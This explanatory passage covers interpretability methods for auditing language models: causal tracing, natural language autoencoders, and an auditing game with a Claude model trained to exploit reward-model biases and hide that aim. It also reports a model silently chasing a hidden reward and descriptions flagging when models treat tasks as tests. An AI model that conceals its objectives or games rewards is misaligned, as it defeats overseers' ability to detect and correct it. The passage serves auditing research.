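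The repaired classifier nearly matched one trained on all four groups, although the researchers never gave it a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. The repair also remained effective after retraining on data in which gender still predicted the label perfectly. Human judgment did better for the worst group than an automatic choice that used gender labels. The researchers could interpret almost none of the model's neurons, its individual units, so they had no sensible way to choose by hand which neurons to remove.

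The result is strong evidence that the classifier relied on gender mostly through the 55 entries. It doesn't show that every entry was named correctly, because the researchers removed them as a group. The researchers had also built the shortcut themselves, so they knew about it in advance. Marks and colleagues say that the method doesn't require this knowledge. That is true of the procedure, but someone who isn't thinking about gender might overlook an entry that responds to "she" or consider it harmless.

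### Where a model stores a fact

Researchers also speak of locating a fact inside a language model. Here, the location is a layer of the model and not a word in its input. One method for finding it is Causal Tracing. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activity at one place in the model and see how far the probability recovers:

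tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) ÷ (original probability − probability with noise)

If restoring the activity around one layer raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461 ÷ 0.922 = 0.5. A large effect means the activity there contains enough information to recover much of the answer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer with the largest tracing effect is not necessarily the best one to change when correcting a fact. The researchers used an editing method called ROME to make GPT-J complete 652 factual statements with false answers, changing one layer at a time. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation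 in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

Hase and colleagues found that edits scored over 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But edits also worked well at layers where tracing found little trace of the fact, which counts against the expectation that they work best where tracing locates it. In other editing tasks, tracing predicted success to some extent when the task was designed to resemble tracing closely, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

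An auditor who has found the layer that matters therefore can't assume it is the right place for a repair. Finding the layer also doesn't show what the activity there represents. Activity that restores "Seattle" might represent the city, the state of Washington or a particular skyline, since each could make "Seattle" more likely.

### Turning internal activity into text

People have to interpret a layer or a dictionary entry before they can use it in an audit, but several newer methods produce words directly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that writes a description of each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, along with five techniques for scoring the descriptions. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activity. The J++ lens uses a simple linear calculation at each layer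 to list words for the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe it as an early result in *Circuits Updates*.

Natural language autoencoders write free descriptions without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They start with two copies of the model under study and train them as a pair:

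1. Run the original model on a text and record its activity, h, at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word).
2. Give h to the first copy, which writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, which tries to reconstruct h.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the squared difference between h and the reconstruction.

The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, because otherwise the first copy produces nonsense. They measure success by the share of variation in the activity that the reconstructions capture. If the squared distance between the activity and its average is typically 10, and the squared distance between the activity and its reconstruction is typically 3, the share is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

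In one investigation, the researchers examined why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that mentioned vodka received a reply in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the writer as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. An auditor who blamed "vodka" because a heat map highlighted it would have attempted the wrong repair.

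### Checking a description

A description that allows a good reconstruction can still be false. The two copies might develop a private code, in which an odd phrase stands for something unrelated to its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words probably carried most of the information.

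Ordinary errors are more common. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers checked many such claims against the original texts and found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether a particular claim was true.

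These checks work for claims about the input, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model is doing with the input need another test, such as editing the description and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet that would normally end in "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words. They used the second copy to turn the original and edited descriptions into activity, then added the difference to the model's own activity. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

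That test may have a simpler explanation, since adding activity associated with "mouse" could make any model more likely to write "mouse". In another experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers asked the model for a random odd number but included a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added random activity of the same kind. The edited word named neither odd nor even, so the description had probably captured how the model represented the reward. However, the model's behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the service.

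They made the edit at the closing angle bracket of the formula, where the model strongly represented the reward. A heat map highlighting this bracket would have been hard to interpret, because the model was storing information about the preceding text there.

Sometimes an auditor can change the situation instead. To check whether descriptions show that a model treats a task as a test, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. In all eleven, the descriptions then mentioned testing less often or just as often, though some differences were small enough to be chance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such mentions on 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. These figures are useful for comparisons, but they don't measure how strongly the model represents the situation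 as a test.

Asking direct questions about the activity is more convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' trials of this approach, rewording a question shifted scores by about ten percentage points, and some answers confidently stated things that were made up. With free descriptions, there is no question to hint at an answer, but each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

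Such tools are increasingly needed because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely toward immediate safety work. Lindsey writes that this trend also makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic says its researchers try to confirm what they find in text descriptions with independent methods before fully trusting it, which is sensible because the descriptions contain many false claims.

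### A planted aim

Researchers can test auditing tools on a model they have trained to have a hidden aim. The model in this case was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

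To win, an auditor must do more than notice the chocolate and find out that the model exploits what it has learned about reward models. Earlier automated auditors managed this with a sparse autoencoder only when its training data included the invented documents. Such tools may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the training data, which an outside auditor might not have.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to an AI agent that could talk to the model and use different sets of tools. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with text descriptions found the aim in 12 to 15 percent of runs, while agents without them found it in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had an entry for chocolate in recipes, which correctly named one behavior but did not indicate the reason for it. The text descriptions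 sometimes labeled the same behavior a known bias of reward models, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

This is a real gain, although the agents still failed in at least 85 percent of runs. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued. The change seems fair, but it helps tools that supply such evidence. The descriptions helped agents connect the odd behaviors to a common cause, but did not help them find significantly more of those behaviors. When agents could search just the early training data, which contained the invented documents, the search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

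The choice of layer mattered too. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the idea connecting them. An auditor who read only the later layer might have reported a collection of strange habits. Auditors can test whether the model has separate habits or pursues high scores by using the five listed preferences that the second stage of training left out. A model that pursues high scores should act on those five too, because it learned from the documents that reward models favor them, but a model with 47 separate habits should not.
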